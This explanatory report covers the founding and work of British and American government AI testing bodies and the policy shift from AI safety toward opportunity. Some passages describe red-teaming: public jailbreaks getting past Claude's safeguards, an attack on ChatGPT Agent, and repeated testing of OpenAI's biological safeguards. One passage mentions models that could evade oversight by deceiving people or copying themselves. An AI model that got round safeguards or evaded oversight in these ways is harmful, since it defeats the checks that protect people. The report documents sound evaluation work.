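# The shift in policy attention from AI safety to AI opportunity and its effect on government AI testing

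## What are government AI evaluation bodies, and what do they need to work?

A government AI evaluation body is a public office that tests AI models and reports its findings to ministers, officials and the companies that built them. It works mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Britain founded the first such body in November 2023, the United States announced its own the same month, and a year later nine countries and the European Commission launched a network of them. Governments then presented advanced AI largely as a risk to manage. From early 2025 many of them began to speak first about growth and national advantage, and Britain and the United States renamed their bodies. It is harder to tell from outside whether the testing changed too.

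### From a British taskforce to an international network

The British body began closer to industrial policy than to safety testing. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce (a foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products run on). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) gives the taskforce's aim as "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models". In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak and discussed the risk of human extinction. In June the government refocused the taskforce on safety and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it, a technology entrepreneur who had publicly warned against rushing towards human-level AI.

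That November Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute kept the safety research. Policy teams in the science and technology department took over finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability, so the testers were no longer responsible for promoting growth. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set the new body's mission, which was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would not regulate, declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release a model.

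The American body followed at President Biden's direction. The US Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, as described in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The body has had three names and is now best known by the second, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

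Cooperation between such bodies was on the agenda from the start. At the Bletchley summit, according to UK AISI, 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to work together on safety evaluations. As the next summit opened in Seoul in May 2024, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced a plan for a global network of institutes, which the US Department of Commerce set out in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The Network first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States as members. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four areas of work: research, common practice in testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries with less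 capacity. The members qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" and made no binding commitments.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before a developer releases a model to the public. British and American testers jointly ran one on the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The scores are two years old and today's models are far stronger, but the procedure is still a fair guide to how testers run these evaluations.

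Government testing of a company's AI models starts with an agreement between the evaluation body and the company. In August 2024, CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported that CAISI also planned to work with its British counterpart to advise both companies on safety improvements.

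Evaluation bodies also need access to the model. In the case described in the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), which uses the American body's original name, staff had access for a limited period before release. They first ran early versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for anything that might have held the model back. They adjusted the prompts and the test environments before running the full set. The practice round matters because a faulty set-up can make a model fail and so look less dangerous than it is.

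The version of the model that testers get matters at least as much. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so asking the public version about pathogens tests how well it refuses but reveals little about what it can do. UK AISI therefore asks, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, for a "helpful only" version, without the training to refuse, alongside the public one. It also asks for the ability to switch safeguards on and off, permission to train the model further, and regular talks with the engineers who know the model best. In the United States, NIST stated in May 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

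The tests of Claude covered biology, cyber attack skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. In many of them the model worked as an agent, meaning that it took a series of actions by itself. The testers' program sent the model a task and a list of tools, the model proposed a command, and the program ran the command inside a sealed virtual computer. The program then added the output to the record and sent everything back, round after round, until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. The testers put three models already on the market through the same tasks, to see what the new one would add. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these scores:

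| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps mean very little, such as the one between 32.5% and 35% on the American cyber test, which is a single challenge out of 40. The testers warned that small differences may fall within the margin of error. The biology results are more informative. On multiple-choice questions about practical research, the model mostly scored well below human experts, but once the American testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Publicly available jailbreaks (inputs written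 to make a model answer what it should refuse) got past the model's safeguards in most of the American tests, and the British testers could also routinely get round them.

Both bodies gave Anthropic their findings before the release. A later case shows more clearly what such feedback can lead to. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, from May to August 2025, British testers repeatedly attacked prototypes of the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between attacks. The two teams met roughly once a week, and the testers filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Over the same summer, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and used them to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is a company's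 account of its own conduct, so its general praise deserves some skepticism, but the details are specific enough to take seriously.

The last step is to publish a report, though some evaluations end without one. For the Claude test, the two bodies published a summary and a long technical report on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the release, but the British body withheld its biology findings. Many evaluations result in much less published material. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* counted 16 models that AISI had evaluated by November 2024 and explained that it could not release all the results because they often contain sensitive material. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST, including some of unreleased models. A count of published reports therefore understates the work done, and outsiders cannot check the quality of the unpublished work.

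Even a full report does not certify that a model is safe. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that nobody should read their results as a judgement on whether Claude was safe or fit for release. They had tested a narrow set of domains for a short time, and had spent far less than it would cost to have a human do the same tasks, so the results may well understate what the model could do for someone willing to spend longer on it.

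### Access, money, staff and political backing

Outsiders notice evaluation bodies' dependence on access to companies' models more than their other needs, and at first that access rested on promises. Sunak had announced that the leading companies pledged the taskforce "priority access" to their systems, but in the institute's founding paper the UK government said only that it would seek the same for the institute. The depth of access also varies. For the 2025 tests, OpenAI supplied unreleased safeguard prototypes and the written reasoning of its internal monitoring models, and it stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI described the collaborations as voluntary and credited this depth of access for what its testers achieved. A company that tired of the arrangement could limit testing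 without refusing it, by handing over the public version a few days before launch.

A few days is only enough time for a quick look at a model. As of late 2024, UK AISI estimated that automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. More detailed manual testing takes another week or two. Full attack exercises by experts, and trials that measure how much a model helps real people with a harmful task, can take several weeks. Its staff therefore write and review the tests and outline the report before they receive a model.

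Ministers set the institute's funding. Britain started with the taskforce's £100 million and promised to continue the institute's 2024–25 budget every year to the end of the decade, provided it could show a continued need. Ritchie and colleagues note that this was far more than its American and European counterparts received. The support also included priority use of a national research computing facility. The need for computing has grown, so a flat budget would buy less knowledge each year. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

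Few people can do this work, and the companies being tested want to hire them too. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, reports that several institutes have struggled to compete with industry pay when hiring and keeping technical staff, and that some have tried joint posts with universities or sabbaticals from companies. UK AISI says it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Skilled staff also help an institute get access to companies' systems, because companies have less reason to open them to testers who would waste their time. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had expected a government testing body to go badly wrong but found that AISI moved as fast as a startup.

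All of this depended on political backing. The British institute owed its existence to a prime minister and the American one to a president, and neither had a statutory footing. A body has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it and sets out its powers, so that a minister alone cannot remove them. In November 2024, a year after the British institute was founded, Ilott and Leung called the government's plan to give it a statutory footing "a critical step" towards the power and independence it needed.

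Law did play some part at the start. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The US Department of Commerce, in *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, described its role under the order as a combination of reporting requirements and voluntary measures. But a duty to report test results is much weaker than a duty to hand over a model for testing, and a later president can cancel an executive order. The European Union had the firmest legal base, since its AI safety unit sits inside the office that implements the AI Act, a statute in force since August 2024. In Britain and the United States, where most of the early testing took place, the testing bodies depended on the companies' goodwill for access to models and on the goodwill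 of the government of the day for money, posts and political protection.

### Words, remit and work

Whether that goodwill lasts depends partly on how a government frames AI, meaning which aspect of it the government puts first. The framing affects which responses look reasonable. A safety framing presents AI mainly as a source of harm to understand and prevent, so testing is an obvious thing to fund. An opportunity framing puts growth, public benefit and national advantage first, so the natural responses are to invest and remove obstacles, and some people may count the tests as obstacles. A security framing treats AI risk as a matter of hostile actors and national defence. It also favours testing, though perhaps on fewer subjects and with less publicity.

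Real documents mix the three. The UK's 2023 founding paper described AI as an opportunity before discussing the risks, and the Network's members wrote of "enormous opportunities" in a statement about safety. The presence of the word "opportunity" therefore proves little, and where it appears and how much emphasis it gets matter more. The meaning of "security" has also changed. In 2023 the UK government defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating all kinds of harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, and AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack. The later security framing is about people who would use AI to attack others, which the 2023 definitions had counted under safety.

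The framing of AI policy, an evaluation body's remit and the body's work often change at different speeds. Framing is the language a government uses, including names, speeches and the order of topics in a strategy. The remit is what the government formally tells the body to do, as recorded in founding papers and ministerial directions. The work is the testing the body carries out, as documented in published evaluations, counts of models tested and developers' own accounts.

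The UK AISI, for example, kept measuring the same cyber skills after the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks how often models complete apprentice-level cyber tasks, the kind that a person with less than a year's experience can do. The rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025. Cyber testing suits a security framing unusually well, though, so the fact that it continued is weak evidence about testing on subjects that suit it less, such as bias or the effects of chatbots on their users.

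## Did governments stop talking about AI safety and start talking about opportunity?

In their joint texts, governments largely shifted from talking about AI safety to talking about opportunity, although the word "opportunity" itself became rarer. The word "safety" appears 12 times in the declaration from the first of four AI summits, held in November 2023, and not at all in the declaration from the fourth, held in February 2026. Innovation language entered the texts before 2025, the year some accounts give for the change. Some governments that signed a text without the word "safety" were still using it elsewhere.

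### Four summits, four texts

The word "safety" disappeared from the summit names after the first meeting. Britain called its meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit, South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, France the AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes an arc from "Safety" through "Action" to "Impact", and adds that each step had its own cause. It is a position paper about the limits of AI testing that mentions the arc only in passing and skips Seoul. Each host also picks its summit's name, so the names are evidence only about the four host governments. The summit texts are better evidence because many governments had to agree on the wording.

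| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Misuse, loss of control, cyber attacks, biotechnology, disinformation | Leaders: none in particular. Ministers: chemical and biological weapons, models that evade oversight | Harm to the integrity of information | Demands on energy and natural resources |
| Main commitments | Study the risks together, adopt risk-based policies | Leaders: support and link safety institutes. Ministers: work out thresholds for severe risk | Widen access, support public-interest AI, study effects on work | Take note of voluntary platforms and principles |
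| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Dozens of countries, including China and India | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund |
| Notable absences | None of the leading AI powers | China | United States, Britain | None of the leading AI powers |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities", but most of the text covers the risks, starting in the third paragraph. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, and gives their developers a particular responsibility for safety testing. The signatories' own agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop risk-based policies in each country, which could differ with national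 circumstances. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records an additional statement on testing by a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies. China signed the broad declaration but did not take part in the testing statement.

Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). It called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", which gave innovation the same rank as safety nine months before the Paris summit.

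Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints it alongside the leaders' text. The ministers' statement is more specific about danger than anything signed at Bletchley. The ministers wrote that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. The statement also has a separate section on innovation, which covers public services, industry, small firms and skills.

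The Paris *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and Planet* contains no thresholds. Its signatories put access to AI and closing digital divides first, followed by openness and ethics, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation, though they credited Bletchley and Seoul with progress on safety. Fuelle and Lang (2025) recount in *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* that President Emmanuel Macron declared it "a time for innovation and acceleration", and that the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions of national security. This is closer to a complaint that the statement took too little notice of risk, so the two refusals should not be read as a joint vote against safety.

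A year later both countries signed in New Delhi. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers, including China, Russia and Iran. "Secure and Trusted AI" is the third of the text's seven themes, after access to AI resources and economic growth. Under that heading, the governments recognised the importance of secure AI systems, voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They did not name any way that people could misuse AI or that it could malfunction.

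The declaration left out safety and risk before any late bargaining took place. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the final text came out on a Saturday night, a day later than expected, after the United States and China had both endorsed it. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already mentioned neither safety nor risk, and it differs from the final version only in small corrections. If negotiators ever cut such language, they did so before then.

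The promises companies made at the summits changed in a similar way. In Seoul, developers agreed to present plans for managing risk under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies at the New Delhi summit made the voluntary Frontier AI Impact Commitments, the first of which is about data on how people use AI in the real world, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

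### Counting the words

Word counts make the comparison more exact, though they are a crude tool. The table below gives counts for the leaders' declarations from Bletchley and Seoul and for the New Delhi Declaration. The counts cover the body of each text and its section headings, but not titles or lists of signatories. They include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" and "pro-innovation", but not related words such as "safe" and "innovative".

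| | Bletchley | Seoul (leaders) | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate length in words | 1,140 | 680 | 910 |
| "safety" | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| "risk" | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| "innovation" | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| "opportunity" | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| "adoption" | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| "voluntary" | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The word "risk" declined first, from about 16 uses per 1,000 words at Bletchley to about 6 in the Seoul leaders' text, while "safety" stayed between 10 and 12. That steady rate is a bit misleading, because by the Seoul summit in May 2024 "safety" had partly become a label for things that already existed. Three of its eight uses in the Seoul text are in the phrase "safety, innovation and inclusivity", and four more are in the names of a summit, documents and institutes.

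The pattern is less consistent for words about growth. Use of "innovation" rose a little, while use of "opportunity" fell. The clearest gains are for "adoption", which in the New Delhi declaration nearly always means the uptake of AI, and "voluntary". The earlier declarations were not binding either, so the ten uses of "voluntary" don't show a loss of legal force, but they do suggest that somebody wanted to emphasize that the declaration isn't binding.

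The biggest weakness of such a count is that the result depends on which text is chosen. The Seoul ministers used "risk" 22 times and "safety" about 20 times in a statement of roughly 1,600 words, which is close to the Bletchley rate. Anyone who counted only that document would conclude that little had changed by 2024. A count can also miss a theme, since the ministers wrote a whole section on innovation without using the word "opportunity". Because the table leaves out Paris, it cannot show whether the decisive drop came in 2025 or 2026.

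Nearly all the governments that warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley in 2023 also endorsed the 2026 New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk". Of the 28 Bletchley countries, only Nigeria and Türkiye did not endorse it. New signatories may help explain the change in wording, since New Delhi had roughly three times as many signatories as Bletchley and many of the newcomers have no frontier AI industry to worry about. The 26 governments that endorsed both texts may still have been worried, because a government can sign a thin text out of courtesy to the host, but none of them considered the missing words important enough to refuse to sign.

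### Vance in Paris

The best-known example of the new language is the speech that JD Vance, the American vice president, gave at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He said his subject was AI opportunity and not AI safety, which had given an earlier summit its name (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025).

Vance said that American AI would remain the world's standard, that the United States would be the partner of choice for countries that wanted to use it, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that it should make workers more productive, which in his view meant it would never replace them. He also attacked two European laws, one on online content and one on data protection, and said that the future of AI would be won by power stations and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

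Vance also argued that the companies asking most insistently for safety rules are very often those already ahead in the market, so governments should ask whether a rule serves the public or the incumbent. This suspicion is reasonable for licences and compliance costs, which large firms bear more easily than small ones. It applies much less to government testing of the largest firms' own models, which costs startups nothing.

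About a minute and a half of the speech was about threats. Vance said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He said his government would block this, protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and work with allies to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. He warned that cheap technology from such regimes would give them access to other countries' information infrastructure. Near the end he said that he was not dismissing all concerns about safety, but that focus mattered.

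So the speech presented AI as both an opportunity and a security issue. It left out dangers that can arise without a hostile state, such as a terrorist group with a capable model or a model that its developer cannot control. The ministers who met in Seoul nine months earlier, including the American one, had described both dangers.

One government's speech is weak evidence of what other governments thought, though it is good evidence of what that government wanted them to hear. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) presented the occasion as a sign of a widening three-way rift over AI. If that is right, the Paris summit showed the leading powers disagreeing about how to govern AI, which is hard to call a common turn towards opportunity.

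### A British plan and a G7 statement

The British government had also shifted its emphasis to opportunity a month earlier, in gentler words. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 contains 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and ministers agreed to take all of them forward. Most concern computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in business and public services. One is to increase public computing for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030.

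The plan's title is a clear case of opportunity framing, but Clifford had also helped to organise the Bletchley summit, and the plan recommends continuing to support and expand AISI and its research on evaluations. At least on paper, then, the British opportunity framing included model testing. It left less room for legislation, and Jakub Kraus, writing for the legal and policy site Lawfare, notes that the government published the plan while still delaying an AI bill.

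*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) focuses on the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. In June 2025, G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". Their main worries were that AI would strain power grids and that some people or countries would miss out on it. An annex set out how small and medium-sized businesses could adopt AI. Two years earlier, the G7 had started the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers. That code covered tests for biological threats, evaluations of models that might replicate themselves, and investment in safety research.

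Kraus compares these documents by reading them in order, without a coding scheme, and they are different kinds of documents. A code of conduct for developers will naturally focus more on risk than a statement with "prosperity" in its title. I would not put much weight on the missing word by itself.

The documents the leaders issued show the shift more clearly, moving from rules for developers in 2023 to a road map for AI adoption in 2025.

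Kraus also looks further back than most accounts do. From 2016 to 2018, G7 governments wrote about AI mainly as a source of benefits and treated risks as secondary, and Kraus describes the path since then as a full circle. A comparison that starts at Bletchley, a year after the release of ChatGPT, starts at the height of official concern, so almost anything later will look like a retreat. Compared with 2018, the 2025 statement looks more like a return to normal, although the G7 leaders of 2018 did ask industry to address safety, bias and misuse.

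Kraus describes the same shift in other forums. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, AI companies signed a pledge to protect elections from deceptive AI content. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it. NATO governments included a section on AI misuse in their 2024 strategy. In 2025 they published a summary of a plan to adopt new technology within 24 months of identifying a need, accepting some procedural risk in order to move faster.

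### What the academic studies measured

Very little research directly measures how governments' language has changed. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), the most systematic study of AI discourse over these years, is about company leaders. It analyses 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025, two from each of seven AI executives and investors. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems.

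Pérez-Urbina tagged individual sentences with codes, such as the promise of a utopian future or the dismissal of a concern. Each code has a weight of 1 or 2. A text's score is its weighted count of pro-doctrine sentences per 1,000 words, minus the same count for anti-doctrine sentences. For example, if a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the engine of progress (weight 2) and four that put efficiency first (weight 1), they add (6 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 2 = 8 points. A second measure shows how one-sided the text is.

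Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text, and four of those five also became more one-sided. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged risks and then managed, justified or resolved them in a way that favoured technology. The exception was a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, in which he acknowledged none.

These results are suggestive, but two texts per person are weak evidence of a trend. Only Sundar Pichai of Google and the investor Vinod Khosla have one text from before ChatGPT and one from after it. Sam Altman's two texts are from the same year. Pérez-Urbina warns that differences may reflect the audience and the occasion more than a change of conviction, and the sample supports this. The most critical text is the one Dario Amodei of Anthropic prepared for the Bletchley summit, and one of the most enthusiastic is Pichai's post about the Paris summit. Executives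 may have matched the host's tone. The study cannot show that executives changed how governments talk, and Pérez-Urbina does not claim that they did. The study describes a global move from safety to action as background but does not measure it.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo written before the Paris summit, draws on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits. It sets out three possible scopes for the series: the governance of advanced AI alone, governance plus the opportunities of advanced AI, or governance plus wider topics such as work and culture. It cites Seoul as a precedent for the second and France's plans as an example of the third. It recommends a core track on advanced AI for the leading countries and companies, and a second track on public benefits open to many more.

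The memo does not measure governments' language, and it states that it is not academic research. It still helps date the change, because it shows that the French organisers had widened the agenda before Vance spoke. Velasco and colleagues also saw a reasonable case for widening it, because a summit series devoted only to danger could seem to ignore what most countries hoped to gain from AI.

### How global was the shift?

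Many of those countries had said so from the beginning. The Bletchley signatories welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and close the development gap. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on "seizing the opportunities" of safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. Joe Biden's administration had introduced the resolution, so the American government had used the word "opportunities" in a title well before Vance used "opportunity" in his.

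India's emphasis in 2026 belongs to this older line of thinking. Fortune reported that many people hoped the New Delhi summit would help middle powers shape AI and stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from keeping most of the benefits. The declaration's passages on affordable access, shared tools, local innovation and skills fit that hope. Vance had wanted other countries to buy American AI and regulate it lightly. Both positions emphasize opportunity, but a government that wants to spread AI more evenly has different reasons for leaving risk out of a text than one that wants to stay ahead.

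The governments concerned also kept using the word "safety" in some places. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, came out in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, including China, India and Britain but not the United States. The report focuses on risks at the frontier of AI, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered.

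In the report's two ministerial forewords, India's minister said more about safety than Britain's, although Britain started the summit series and India hosted the summit whose declaration never mentions safety. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, wrote that safety and security "remain critical priorities", and praised model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. He added that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to institutions that are ready for AI. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister, wrote about trust, adoption, prosperity and growth, and used the word "safety" only in the report's name.

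Kraus lists further exceptions from 2025: new state laws in California, Texas and Utah, joint testing by several safety institutes, a first dialogue on AI between Britain and China, and a consensus from Singapore on safety research priorities. He considers such efforts increasingly the exception. That seems fair for leaders' summits but less so for technical work, which continued less prominently.

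The shift in joint declarations was close to worldwide, since 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi text, which dropped "safety" and "risk". Changes in what individual governments say are well documented for the United States and Britain, and fairly well for France. For Japan and South Korea, the evidence in Kraus's account is indirect, mostly new laws that favour innovation. Most of the other signatories probably didn't shift much. They had already put development first in 2023, when the British hosts set the agenda, and a host who shared that priority wrote the 2026 text. The few governments that clearly changed their language include the two with the most advanced testing bodies, and risk language returned in both later in 2026.

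## Why did the language change?

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 cannot fully explain the shift from safety to opportunity, because France had turned against strict AI rules more than a year earlier. Commentators also point to competition with China, the search for economic growth, lobbying by AI companies, and a backlash against warnings that had not come true. We would expect different governments to shift, and at different times, under each explanation.

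### Changes of government

If elections caused the change, governments should have changed their language soon after a new party took power, and those where the same party stayed in power should have kept theirs. Most other governments fit this pattern badly, but the United States fits it well. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and Vance spoke in Paris three weeks later.

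| Government | Change in language or policy | New party in power? |
|---|---|---|
| France | Late 2023: opposes binding rules for general-purpose models | No |
| Britain | January 2025: publishes the AI Opportunities Action Plan | Yes, since July 2024 |
| United States | January 2025: revokes Biden's executive order | Yes, that month |
| Canada | June 2025: puts economic benefits ahead of regulation | No, but a new prime minister |
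| European Commission | November 2025: proposes to delay rules on high-risk AI | No, same president since 2019 |
| Australia | December 2025: drops plans for mandatory guardrails | No |

France changed its position under the same president. Kraus recounts that it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then 18 months later joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation instead. In Australia, the Labor government shelved ten guardrails that its own former industry minister had flagged, as Johnson reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (2025). Canada's Liberals also stayed in power, but their new AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised to stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025).

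Britain changed government, but the incoming party, Labour, had promised more regulation. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) points out that Labour's manifesto committed it to binding rules for a handful of AI companies. As late as December 2024, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) described Britain as the exception to a general retreat from AI safety, because Labour was mostly keeping the Conservatives' safety commitments. The government published its AI opportunities plan in January 2025.

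Kraus considers the Trump administration the main cause of the wider shift among governments. The administration threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules and lobbied against the AI Act, so governments that wanted good relations with Washington had a reason to talk less about regulation. The timing fits Canada, Australia and the European Commission, but France's shift in 2023 and the Seoul declaration of May 2024, which ranked innovation equally with safety, came before Trump returned to office.

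### Competition with China

American fear of losing an AI race to China predates the change in language. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates it to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg cited this fear in the Senate in 2018 to argue against limits on facial recognition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) attributes Washington's lack of interest in regulating AI to the same fear, but also notes that Biden and Trump shared it, so it cannot by itself explain why their policies differed.

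Officials in the Biden and Trump administrations drew different conclusions from the race with China. Many of Biden's officials worried that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) might arrive soon and give the first country to build it lasting dominance. They restricted China's access to advanced chips while supporting safety work at home. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. If the race is measured by market share, a rule that slows American companies directly weakens the country's position.

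The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. Sacks said the release proved Trump right. The release may have made the decision easier to defend, but it came too late to have caused it.

There is also some doubt that China is running the race Washington describes, though Washington's belief in it can change policy whether or not it is correct. According to Transformer, China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, so the two sources are not independent.

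### The search for growth

In most of these cases, governments changed their language with or without an election and gave economic reasons for what they did, as we would expect if the cause was a desire for growth. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) connects the Commission's proposed changes to the AI Act with its February 2025 promise to cut regulatory burdens, and with a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. The Commission proposed delaying the stricter rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 (Cyprus Mail, *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech*, 2025).

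Australia's government followed its Productivity Commission's advice and put capturing opportunities first among the three goals of its national AI plan and keeping people safe last, according to Information Age's *National AI plan takes light touch regulatory approach*. It also founded an AI safety institute under the plan. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) finds that African governments tend to put opportunity first because they want to catch up with richer countries.

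Legislators talk about opportunity in similar terms. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debates on AI and work in 33 parliaments, classed 38% of the talk about opportunity under competitiveness and innovation, and another 35% under productivity, new jobs and labour shortages. Productivity was bound to come up in debates about work, so the competitiveness figure is more informative.

The weakness of this explanation is that governments wanted growth in 2023 too. Something must have made AI look like a better source of it. Kraus points to AI revenue (OpenAI's had passed $10 billion a year by mid-2025) and to France's interest in Mistral, a French AI startup that raised €105 million a few months before France changed its position. Pérez-Urbina adds technical breakthroughs and venture capital, which put more than $100 billion into AI companies in 2024. These factors are plausible, but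 they could explain a change at almost any date after the release of ChatGPT.

### Lobbying

Companies argued against regulation. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and a former minister under Macron, warned that the AI Act could kill the company. In California, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a 2024 bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release. The site told residents that the bill would let China take the lead, Transformer reports. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

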